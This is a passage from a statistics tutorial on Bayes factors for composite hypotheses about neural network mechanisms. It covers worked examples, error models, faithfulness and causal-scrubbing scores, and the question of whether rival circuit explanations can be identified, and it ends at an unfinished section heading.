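# Computing Bayes factors for composite hypotheses about neural network mechanisms

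## What is a Bayes factor, and why are claims about network mechanisms composite?

A Bayes factor measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second, so a factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under the first. Harold Jeffreys developed the method in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*, and Alan Turing arrived at it independently at about the same time. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) is the standard review.

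Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also test rival hypotheses against data. One might propose that a particular part of a language model copies a name from the start of a sentence to its end, while another thinks it does not. A Bayes factor seems like a natural way to compare the two claims. Such claims leave details open, so they seldom fix the probability of any experimental result, and computing the Bayes factor requires averaging over those details.

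### Networks, circuits and interventions

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input. Developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the algorithm that the network learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Mechanistic interpretability, the field this paper surveys, tries to reconstruct that algorithm from the weights and activations.

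A mechanism hypothesis is a claim about how a trained network produces a behaviour, for example which components are involved and what they compute. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat every description of a component as a hypothesis to be validated, and that the field has too often treated such descriptions as conclusions.

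Many mechanism hypotheses concern a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, formally define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph with at least one path from input to output. On their account, a circuit gives only the "where" of an explanation, which also needs a "what", the algorithm the circuit implements.

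Researchers test these claims with interventions, in which they change an internal activation or remove a component and record how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the model reads "the capital of France is" while the researcher swaps in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the swapped activations carried information about the country. Removing a component, or ablating it, is also a swap, because another value has to replace the missing activation. A faithfulness score measures how well a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when all activations outside the circuit are replaced in this way.

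### From likelihood to Bayes factor

A simple hypothesis fixes a single probability distribution over the data. The entry *Simple hypothesis* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the example "X is subject to the Poisson law with parameter 1". A composite hypothesis only restricts the distribution to a set with more than one member (Nikulin, *Composite hypothesis*). "X is subject to a Poisson law" is composite because the parameter is unstated.

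The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a fully specified hypothesis. A simple hypothesis has one likelihood. A composite hypothesis has as many as there are ways to fill in its open details, and to get one number out of them a Bayesian averages. Write $D$ for the data, $H$ for the hypothesis and $\theta$ for whatever $H$ leaves open. The average is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence:

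$$p(D \mid H) = \int p(D \mid \theta, H)\,\pi(\theta \mid H)\,d\theta$$

The function $\pi(\theta \mid H)$ is the parameter prior: the weights that a researcher gives, before seeing the data, to the different ways of filling in the details. The Bayes factor for $H_1$ against $H_2$ is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods:

$$B_{12} = \frac{p(D \mid H_1)}{p(D \mid H_2)}$$

When both hypotheses are simple there is nothing to average over, and the Bayes factor is a plain likelihood ratio.

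Someone who wants to know how probable a hypothesis is after the data needs one more ingredient, the prior odds: how much more probable that person held $H_1$ to be than $H_2$ beforehand. Bayes's theorem then gives

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The prior odds are easy to confuse with the parameter prior, but only the parameter prior affects the Bayes factor. Two people who assign different prior odds can still agree on how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over the other. If they use different parameter priors in the integral, they will compute different Bayes factors from the same data.

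Statisticians often report the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, measured in nats; one nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Kass and Raftery point out that this logarithm also compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data, whether or not either is true. Under each hypothesis, we predict the observations one at a time, using the earlier ones to update each prediction. Each prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual observation, and the log Bayes factor is the difference between the two hypotheses' total scores.

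### What "this head copies the name" leaves open

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a well-studied hypothesis about a mechanism in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It examines how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John handed a drink to". The model nearly always ranks "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word position to another. Three of these, the Name Mover Heads, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For all three heads, the name was among the five top-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

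So "this head copies the name" has good support as a description, but it is badly underspecified as a statistical hypothesis. The most obvious gap is effect size. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one name minus its score for the other and averages 3.56. If the head copies the name, removing it should reduce that difference, but the claim doesn't specify whether by 2% or by 60%. The same omission appears in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), where the prompt for writing hypotheses about circuit components instructs an AI agent to state what the component computes, which positions it operates on and what it contributes downstream, but not how large that contribution is.

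The size of the effect also depends on the rest of the network. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They called the compensating heads Backup Name Mover Heads and guessed that the network had learned this redundancy from dropout, which disables parts of a network at random during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also reports compensation for many later-layer heads in several models, though it is never complete.

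*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that some components constantly counteract a head's signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. Of the ten heads that the paper's intervention could reach in the GPT-2 small name circuit, seven followed this proportional rule, and all seven counteracted the signal. Whichever account is right, a head that copies names can have a tiny measured effect, and the claim that it copies names does not specify the size of that effect.

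The value that replaces the removed activation also matters. Researchers use zeros, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally sized circuits and counted how often the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better faithfulness score. On a task about comparing years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with values from other prompts and in 53.4% of the same pairs with zeros. A hypothesis that doesn't specify the replacement method therefore leaves open a choice that can reverse a comparison between circuits.

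The claim that a head "copies the name" also doesn't specify which inputs it covers. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on variants that repeat the indirect object, and found that the Name Mover Heads changed their attention noticeably in the full model but hardly at all in the isolated circuit. The claim could include or exclude those sentences. It also doesn't specify whether copying names is all the head does. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirms from the weights that the heads copy names, and finds that each also implements many other relations.

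Each set of answers to these questions gives a different probability for the same experimental result, so the claim is composite. Nearly every mechanism hypothesis is also composite as people state it.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher removes one head while the model completes 20 prompts, and on 14 of them the answer changes in the direction that the copying claim predicts. If the prompts are independent and each has the same chance $\theta$ of a change in that direction, how strongly does this result favour the claim over the hypothesis that $\theta = 1/2$?

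The coin-toss view is simple because it fixes $\theta$ at 0.5. Fourteen hits and six misses can fall in 38,760 orders, each with probability $0.5^{20}$, a little under one in a million. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.037 for 14 hits in 20 tosses.

The copying claim fixes no rate. One way to express complete openness is to spread the weight evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, which makes the marginal likelihood

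$$\int_0^1 38{,}760\;\theta^{14}(1-\theta)^{6}\,d\theta = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048$$

Twenty prompts can produce 21 different counts, from 0 to 20, and if all hit rates are equally likely beforehand, each count has a probability of 0.048. The Bayes factor is 0.048/0.037, or 1.3. Someone who began with even odds would end with odds of 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%, and someone who began at 4 to 1 against would move from 20% to 24%. A hit rate of 70% is therefore weak evidence here, with a log Bayes factor of about a quarter of a nat.

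Scoring the composite claim by its best-fitting rate overstates the evidence for it. That rate is 0.7, which gives the data a probability of 0.19 and a ratio of 5.2 over the coin toss. If the researcher had committed to 0.7 in advance, 5.2 would be the correct Bayes factor, since both hypotheses would be simple. But the researcher took 0.7 from the data, and so scored the claim by its most successful version and ignored all the versions that did badly.

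The difference between averaging and maximising is easier to see when other possible outcomes are included. Each cell below gives the probability of the count and, in brackets, the ratio of that probability to the one in the coin-toss row.

| Rate | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.037 | 0.00018 |
| Spread evenly over 0 to 1 | 0.048 (0.27) | 0.048 (1.3) | 0.048 (263) |
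| Spread evenly over 0.5 to 1 | 0.048 (0.27) | 0.092 (2.5) | 0.095 (526) |
| Best fit after the fact | 0.176 (1) | 0.19 (5.2) | 0.285 (1,574) |

With 10 hits, the averaged ratio is 0.27, which is evidence of 3.7 to 1 for the coin toss. The maximised ratio is exactly 1. It can never be lower, because the open hypothesis includes a rate of 0.5, so the maximised ratio can never count against that hypothesis. Classical statistics uses the maximised ratio too, but corrects for this by comparing it with the values it tends to take when the simpler hypothesis is true. By that standard, the maximised ratio of 5.2 just misses the usual 5% threshold. Without the correction, the maximised ratio overstates the evidence for the open hypothesis.

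Averaging corrects for flexibility automatically. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) explains that a hypothesis has a total probability of 1 to distribute over possible outcomes, and a flexible one has to divide it among many. The hypothesis with the evenly spread rate gives 3 hits the same probability as 14, and the probability it puts on 3 doesn't help it when 14 are observed. This automatic penalty is called Occam's razor. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the explanation to David MacKay's 1992 work and treats the automatic razor as well established. There is still dispute over whether to add a manual razor by also giving complicated hypotheses lower prior odds.

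*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) quantifies the penalty by writing the marginal likelihood as the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1. For the rate spread over 0 to 1, that factor is 0.048/0.19, or about 0.25. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) explains that, with a single free parameter, the factor is roughly the width of the range that fits the data divided by the width of the range the prior allowed, so a broader prior lowers the marginal likelihood.

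Narrowing the prior raises the Bayes factor. If a head copies the correct name, removing it should not push most answers the wrong way, so there is a case for spreading the rate over only 0.5 to 1. This halves the allowed range, which raises the Occam factor to 0.48, the marginal likelihood to 0.092 and the Bayes factor to 2.5. The result therefore depends on how exactly the researcher states what the claim implies, even when the data stay the same.

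The penalty comes from spread in the predictions, not from the number of open details. If the copying claim also left open how the head behaves on computer code, the penalty would not change here, because none of the 20 prompts contains code. Leaving the effect size open adds a large penalty because it affects the predictions for every prompt. The integral in this example has an exact answer, but with many open details it usually does not and must be approximated.

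### Verbal scales

Several scales label ranges of the Bayes factor. On Jeffreys' scale, as condensed by Kass and Raftery, a factor up to 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3.2 to 10 is substantial, 10 to 100 is strong, and above 100 is decisive. Kass and Raftery's own scale has boundaries at 3, 20 and 150 and calls the upper three classes positive, strong and very strong. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale*, a page from an online statistics textbook, lists another version by Lee and Wagenmakers, with boundaries at 3, 10, 30 and 100 and labels from anecdotal to extreme.

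These scales are conventions, and they can disagree. Jeffreys calls a factor of 15 strong, while Kass and Raftery call it only positive and describe their categories as a rough description of scientific standards, not a calibration. The right threshold also depends on the stakes. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that forensic evidence should convict on its own only if it yields posterior odds of at least 1,000 to 1. For the 14 prompts, both averaged factors, 1.3 and 2.5, fall in the lowest class of all three scales, whereas the maximised factor, 5.2, would have counted as "substantial", "positive" or "moderate", depending on the scale.

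## What are the data, and does a mechanism hypothesis have a likelihood?

In research on neural networks, the data for a Bayes factor can be either measurements a researcher makes on a trained network or the examples the network was trained on. Researchers use the same formula in both cases, but to answer different questions.

### Two comparisons with one formula

In a comparison of explanations, the data are measurements on one trained network, such as the change in its output when someone removes a head. The hypotheses are researchers' accounts of that network, and the Bayes factor compares how well those accounts predict the measurements. The experiment with one removed head and 20 prompts is an example.

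In a comparison of learned solutions, the data are the training set, and the hypotheses are solutions that a network could learn from it. For example, a network trained on a few thousand sums could store the answers in something like a lookup table or learn a rule for adding. The Bayes factor compares how probable the training examples are under each solution, averaged over all the weight settings that implement it. The likelihood is easy to compute for a single weight setting, and the difficulty is in averaging over them. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the actual words gives the probability of the training text. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of that product, divided by the number of words.

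The two comparisons need separate evidence. Even if the training sums favour the addition rule over the lookup table by 1,000 nats, a particular network may contain the lookup table, perhaps because its training stopped early, and only measurements on that network can show this. Interventions might also show that a network adds by rule, but this would not establish that the training data favoured the rule, since another run from different starting weights could have ended with the table. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that interpretability research has mostly described which mechanisms trained networks have and has done less to explain how and why they form.

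Comparing learned solutions can at most supply prior odds for comparing explanations. If training behaves roughly like Bayesian updating, someone who knows that the training data strongly favour the rule has a reason to expect it before looking inside the network.

### Why an exact claim has a likelihood of 0 or 1

An explanation of a network's mechanism has no ready-made likelihood. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. The researcher also has all the weights. A hypothesis that predicts the exact output for a given prompt and intervention therefore gives the measurement a probability of either 1 or 0. If it predicts a logit difference of 3.20 and the measured value is 3.21, the hypothesis is false, and no other evidence can change that.

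Almost every account of a language model is false by that standard. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) raises this problem for causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a network. Causal abstraction treats equivalence as all-or-nothing, which makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to reason about.

Most circuit claims, by contrast, predict too little. "These 26 heads carry out the task" only lists parts. Researchers can run the circuit with everything else replaced, but that gives one output per prompt and doesn't specify how far the full network can deviate from it before the difference counts against the claim. The field has no agreed answer. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, and suggests that statisticians could define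 a measure of the "variance explained" by a circuit.

Asiaee brings in probability by treating inputs and interventions as random draws from a stated population. A claim about that population, such as "removing this head changes the answer on 70% of these prompts", then has an ordinary likelihood, which is why the 20-prompt experiment had one. But this rate only summarises a mechanism's effects, and very different mechanisms can have the same rate.

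To use a hypothesis's prediction for each prompt, the researcher has to add an error model, a probability distribution for the difference between the prediction and what the network does. Scientists do this whenever they fit a curve to measurements. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to propose equations and Bayesian inference to score them against experiments. An equation and its parameters define a distribution over the data only after the researchers choose a family of error distributions, such as the Gaussian.

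*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) adds an error model to yes-or-no predictions. The task is to identify hidden circuits of logic gates, not neurons, from their outputs, with up to 3,924 candidates. Each candidate makes a definite prediction for every output, so without this model a single mismatch would reduce its likelihood to 0. The error model gives the predicted output a probability of 0.99 and the other output 0.01. Each mismatch therefore lowers a candidate's likelihood by a factor of 99, or 4.6 nats, relative to a candidate that predicted correctly. Candidates without mismatches all get the same update, so the data cannot rank them.

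The invented error rate does little harm in that task. After 18 questions, candidates that the answers had refuted held only 2.7% of the probability. But one candidate in that task is exactly right, and the answers soon show that the others are wrong. With a neural network, every candidate is somewhat wrong on nearly every prompt, so the Bayes factor depends on how heavily the error model penalises each miss.

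### Why faithfulness scores are not likelihoods

Researchers already have numbers for how well a circuit matches a network, so it is tempting to use those. Asiaee describes a common one. It starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted version, for example with the names changed. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's activations from the clean run, and measures how much of the original logit difference comes back:

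$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Asiaee limits this to the range 0 to 1 and averages it over prompts. The averages ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 for circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the name task in GPT-2 small.

The ratio of the average recoveries, 0.972/0.959 = 1.01, is not a Bayes factor. A likelihood is the probability of the whole set of measurements, so doubling the number of prompts roughly doubles the log likelihood ratio, while average recovery stays about the same and only becomes more precise.

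The score also depends on how severe the test is. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a hidden layer of a small image classifier from 512 units to 256, then swapped some of the remaining activations between images. The best reduced version agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. To have a likelihood, a hypothesis would have to give a probability for the results of both tests.

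*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fits many such scores into one framework. It treats an explanation as a simpler model used to answer questions about the network, with a discrepancy measure to grade the answers. Circuit faithfulness is a special case. A discrepancy measure can rank explanations, but it doesn't give the probability of a discrepancy of that size if the explanation is right. The paper proposes a likelihood for measurements given an explanation, but only as future work and without a formula.

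The best-known attempt to score a whole hypothesis is *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022. Each hypothesis consists of the network, a simpler diagram of the computation, and a mapping between the two. In one toy example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and a later component tests whether either check succeeded. If so, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The third number shouldn't matter, and activations that are unimportant under the hypothesis can come from any input.

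The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes all the kinds of swap that the hypothesis allows, and measures the network's loss afterwards. "Loss recovered" puts the result on a scale where 100% is the loss of the untouched network and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

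Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A hypothesis with three important heads and an explanation of the inputs to two of them recovered 88%. Adding an explanation of the third head's inputs reduced this to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. In a second model, the researchers studied induction, in which a network continues a sequence by copying what followed the same word earlier. A simple hypothesis recovered 35%, and one that let information flow through more pathways recovered 86%.

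The loss-recovered metric gives high scores to vague hypotheses, which a marginal likelihood would penalise. For example, a hypothesis that allows no swaps explains nothing, but it recovers 100% of the loss because it leaves the network unchanged.

The loss is often minus the log probability of the correct answers under the scrubbed network, whereas the likelihood is the probability of the researcher's measurements under the hypothesis. The two are easy to confuse because both involve probabilities. Averaging the loss can also hide large errors. The blog post *Interpretability As A Science* gives an example in which the losses on two inputs are 0.4 and −0.2 before a change to the model and −2.9 and 3.1 after it. Both pairs add up to 0.2, so the change does not show up in the total.

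A few months after publication, one of causal scrubbing's developers wrote of its percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later comment, the team still called the percentage the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers, which may well be true. Redwood Research also acknowledges an inconsistency. The algorithm allows only swaps that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent, but in practice the researchers accept hypotheses that recover less than 100%. An error model would have to specify how large a shortfall to expect from a good but incomplete hypothesis.

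One faithfulness measure, the KL divergence, is directly linked to likelihood. It measures how far the circuit's next-word probabilities are from the full network's. If a researcher samples words from the full network and treats them as data, each circuit assigns those words a probability, and the difference between two circuits' divergences is the expected log Bayes factor per word. If that difference is 0.01 nats, the expected log Bayes factor is 10 nats for 1,000 words and 1,000 nats for 100,000. Because the researcher can sample as many words as they like, they can make the Bayes factor as large as they like, even if both circuits are wrong.

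### From squared errors to a Bayes factor

Suppose two circuits each predict the logit difference between the right and the wrong name on 500 prompts. The mean squared error is 0.40 for circuit A and 0.44 for circuit B. Their typical errors are therefore 0.63 and 0.66. The logit difference averages about 3.6 in GPT-2 small, so most people would consider the two circuits equally accurate.

To get likelihoods, assume that each measurement equals the circuit's prediction plus an independent Gaussian error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the variance is the same for both circuits, everything cancels except the squared errors:

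$$\ln B_{AB} = \frac{n\,(\text{MSE}_B - \text{MSE}_A)}{2\sigma^2}$$

With 500 prompts and a variance of 0.4, this is 500 × 0.04 / 0.8, or 25 nats, which turns the near-tie into odds of 72 billion to 1 for circuit A. The same squared errors give very different answers under other assumptions.

| Error variance | Independent observations | Log Bayes factor | Odds for circuit A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 500 | 25 nats | 72 billion to 1 |
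| 4 | 500 | 2.5 nats | 12 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 nats | 1.6 to 1 |

The data can help to choose the variance. Circuit A's errors have a mean square of 0.4, which is what we would expect if the variance were 0.4. If the prompts are independent, these errors favour a variance of 0.4 over 4 by about 350 nats. Averaging over the variance, with the usual vague prior for both circuits, gives a log Bayes factor of 23.8 nats, nearly the same as fixing the variance at 0.4. So if the variance were the only problem, the result of about 25 nats would be fairly reliable.

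Dependence between prompts is a bigger problem, and it can't be detected from the two mean squared errors. Suppose the 500 prompts come from ten templates, each filled in with 50 pairs of names. A circuit that misjudges one prompt from a template will probably misjudge the other 49 in the same way. In the extreme case, each template's 50 prompts count as a single observation, so the researcher has ten observations and a log Bayes factor of 0.5.

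The effective number of independent prompts is probably between these extremes. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is that $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 85 independent ones, and the log Bayes factor falls by five-sixths, to about 4.2 nats, or odds of 70 to 1.

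Templates are common in this field, as in the study of the name circuit, so a researcher who reports a Bayes factor for two circuits should state the error variance and what counts as one observation. Comparing the circuits template by template also helps, because the case for circuit A is stronger if it does better on nine of the ten templates than if two unusual templates produce the whole difference. Writing new templates adds more evidence than putting new names into the old ones.

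### How much do effects vary in real networks?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what a realistic error model has to include. The experiments used three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, one of them tuned to follow instructions.

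In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each connection on individual prompts was computed by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from an altered prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. The effect varies because it depends on features of the prompt that a claim like "this connection matters" leaves out. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt gives the same number, so the variation isn't noise in the usual sense.

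The error model still has to allow for that variation. Suppose a claim predicts an effect of 1 on every prompt, and the true effects average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prompt with an effect of 1.5 is then unremarkable. But under an error model with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be five standard deviations from the prediction, and that one prompt would lower the claim's log-likelihood by 12.5 nats relative to a perfect prediction. A more detailed claim that predicts which prompts have large effects could justify a smaller error variance and would have a higher likelihood.

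Computing exact effects is too slow for most work, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, which adds error. Méloux and colleagues compared one gradient method with the exact effects, and the method's standard deviation across prompts often exceeded its mean.

To study whole circuits, they then made 100 resampled versions of each dataset by drawing prompts with replacement, and ran the full discovery procedure on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 for resampling, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. It averaged 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Results for resampling ranged from 0.33, for the instruction-tuned Llama on the year task, to 1.00, for GPT-2 small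 on verb agreement, where the circuit was a single connection.

The resampled circuits also gave a different answer from the full network on 44% of inputs on average, compared with 30% for circuits found on new datasets. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits generalise poorly to small variations in the data. But their detailed results suggest that the low overlap under resampling may partly reflect something unusual about the original datasets. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the name task, resampled circuits disagreed with the network on 69% of inputs, but so did most circuits found without resampling. Circuits found on new datasets disagreed on 22%.

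The evidence on settings is easier to interpret. For the same Llama model on the year task, the procedure found a circuit with 10 connections under one choice of score averaging and replacement activations, and a circuit with 28 under another. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full network about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs.

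Circuits can vary this much without being arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small while varying the settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any of these circuits, and the most common one appeared in 92% of them. They note that the Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it could hide a stable core. Their study also covers only one family of discovery methods and three simple tasks.

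*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measure it. It also notes that the network compensates for a removed head differently on different inputs.

A realistic error model for a circuit claim therefore needs several parts:

$$\text{measured effect} = \text{predicted effect} + \text{setting error} + \text{template error} + \text{prompt error}$$

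All prompts from one template share the same template error, and all measurements made with one procedure share the same setting error. The researcher has to estimate or average over a separate variance for each. If all measurements use one procedure, the data contain no information about the size of the setting error, however many prompts there are. The calculation that gave 25 nats included only the prompt error.

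## Can the data tell rival mechanisms apart?

An error model gives each mechanism hypothesis a likelihood, but two rival hypotheses can have the same likelihood. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different probability distributions over the data, so that enough data would single out the true value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria.

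### When more data cannot help

If each possible dataset is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, the Bayes factor is always 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions, so no experiment can favour one over the other.

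Two hypotheses can also allow the same distributions but weight them differently. Suppose one researcher thinks that a head copies the correct name, and another thinks that it suppresses the wrong one. Either way, removing the head should shrink the gap between the two names' scores and change some answers. If the data only record how often the answer changes, both accounts have the same open detail, the rate $\theta$, and the same likelihood for each value of it. Only the parameter priors differ:

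$$B_{12} = \frac{\int p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi_1(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi_2(\theta)\,d\theta} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\pi_1(\theta^*)}{\pi_2(\theta^*)}$$

The arrow denotes the limit as the data accumulate and the rate settles at some value $\theta^*$. Suppose the first researcher spreads the rate evenly over 0.5 to 1 and the second spreads it over 0 to 1. With 14 changes in 20 prompts, the Bayes factor is 1.9 in favour of copying. With 1,400 changes in 2,000 prompts it is 2.0, and it can never go higher while the rate stays at 70%. That factor of 2 comes entirely from the priors, because the Bayes factor would have been exactly 1 if both researchers had used the same prior.

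The researchers could settle the matter by recording the two names' scores separately. Removing the head should lower the correct name's score if the head works by copying, and raise the wrong name's score if it works by suppression. Identifiability therefore depends on the measurements as well as the hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows formally that, when some explanation fits exactly, dropping a type of question about the network can enlarge the set of explanations that fit but cannot shrink it.

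### How many explanations fit a tiny network?

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two search strategies that researchers use on larger models.

The "where-then-what" strategy first looks for a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

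In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. The usual test is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result with those from another input, and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. They found placements in the network with perfect accuracy for both, 159 in all, not counting redundant variants.

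As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low because the search skipped the denser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. This suggests that there may be less ambiguity in networks that have to use their neurons efficiently, but it gives no reason to expect the ambiguity to disappear.

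The 85 circuits all give the same 0-or-1 answers, so on these coarse data the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1. They may still differ in the exact scores behind the answers, or in what they imply about other interventions. Another problem is that interchange intervention accuracy tests each explanation on its own set of swaps. An explanation that places a result in neurons 1 and 2 is tested on those neurons, while its rival is tested on neuron 3. To compute a Bayes factor, a researcher would have to fix one list of interventions and derive predictions from both explanations for every result on it.

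The large number of candidate explanations is less of a problem than finding measurements on which they disagree. If all 45,702 started out equally probable, one would need an advantage of about 10.7 nats over each of the others to reach even odds against all of them combined. A few hundred informative measurements could easily provide that.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, even if the sparsest circuit is preferred. They leave open whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network may be content with any explanation that works. For anyone who does want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out.

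### Can finer measurements break the tie?

A series of blog posts called *Which Circuit is it?* studied the problem in an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each of two hidden layers. In *How far can observation take us*, several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and the researchers tried to separate the two best, numbered 34 and 44. When they added noise to the inputs, both subcircuits sometimes disagreed with the full network, but neither was clearly better. Inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10, didn't separate them either. After the researchers retrained the network without noise, the tests gave conflicting rankings, with subcircuit 44 more robust to noise and subcircuit 47 better at generalising.

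Interventions slightly favored subcircuit 34. Its output tracked the full network's more closely when the researchers changed neurons that both contained. Extreme changes were uninformative because nearly every subcircuit passed.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports a clearer result. The researchers swapped either a whole subcircuit or everything outside it between a run on the original input and a run on an altered one. Many subcircuits got perfect scores on the first test, but subcircuit 34 alone scored highest on the second. However, "subcircuit 34" specifies only which neurons to keep, and the different choices of connections between those neurons all scored the same on the second test.

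These subcircuits do produce different scores before rounding to 0 or 1, so a Bayes factor based on the scores would not be 1. Its value would depend on the error model and the inputs the researcher chose. In the noise test, subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's scores more closely on the input (0, 0), while subcircuit 34 agreed with the network's rounded answers more often.

Rival mechanisms can also tie in real language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences with the right name when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one circuit, their method penalises the next for reusing its connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name 100% of the time but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has many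 valid mechanisms for the task, and that no single circuit should count as *the* mechanism.

In their own removal test, removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Removing the second circuit had nearly the same effect. If the network could use either circuit, accuracy should have stayed high, unless the few shared connections are essential. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the drop in accuracy partly reflects how the circuits were selected. Still, a circuit that works alone may not work the same way inside the full network, and a Bayes factor computed only from the accuracy of isolated circuits would not detect such a difference.

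### Maps that make any algorithm fit

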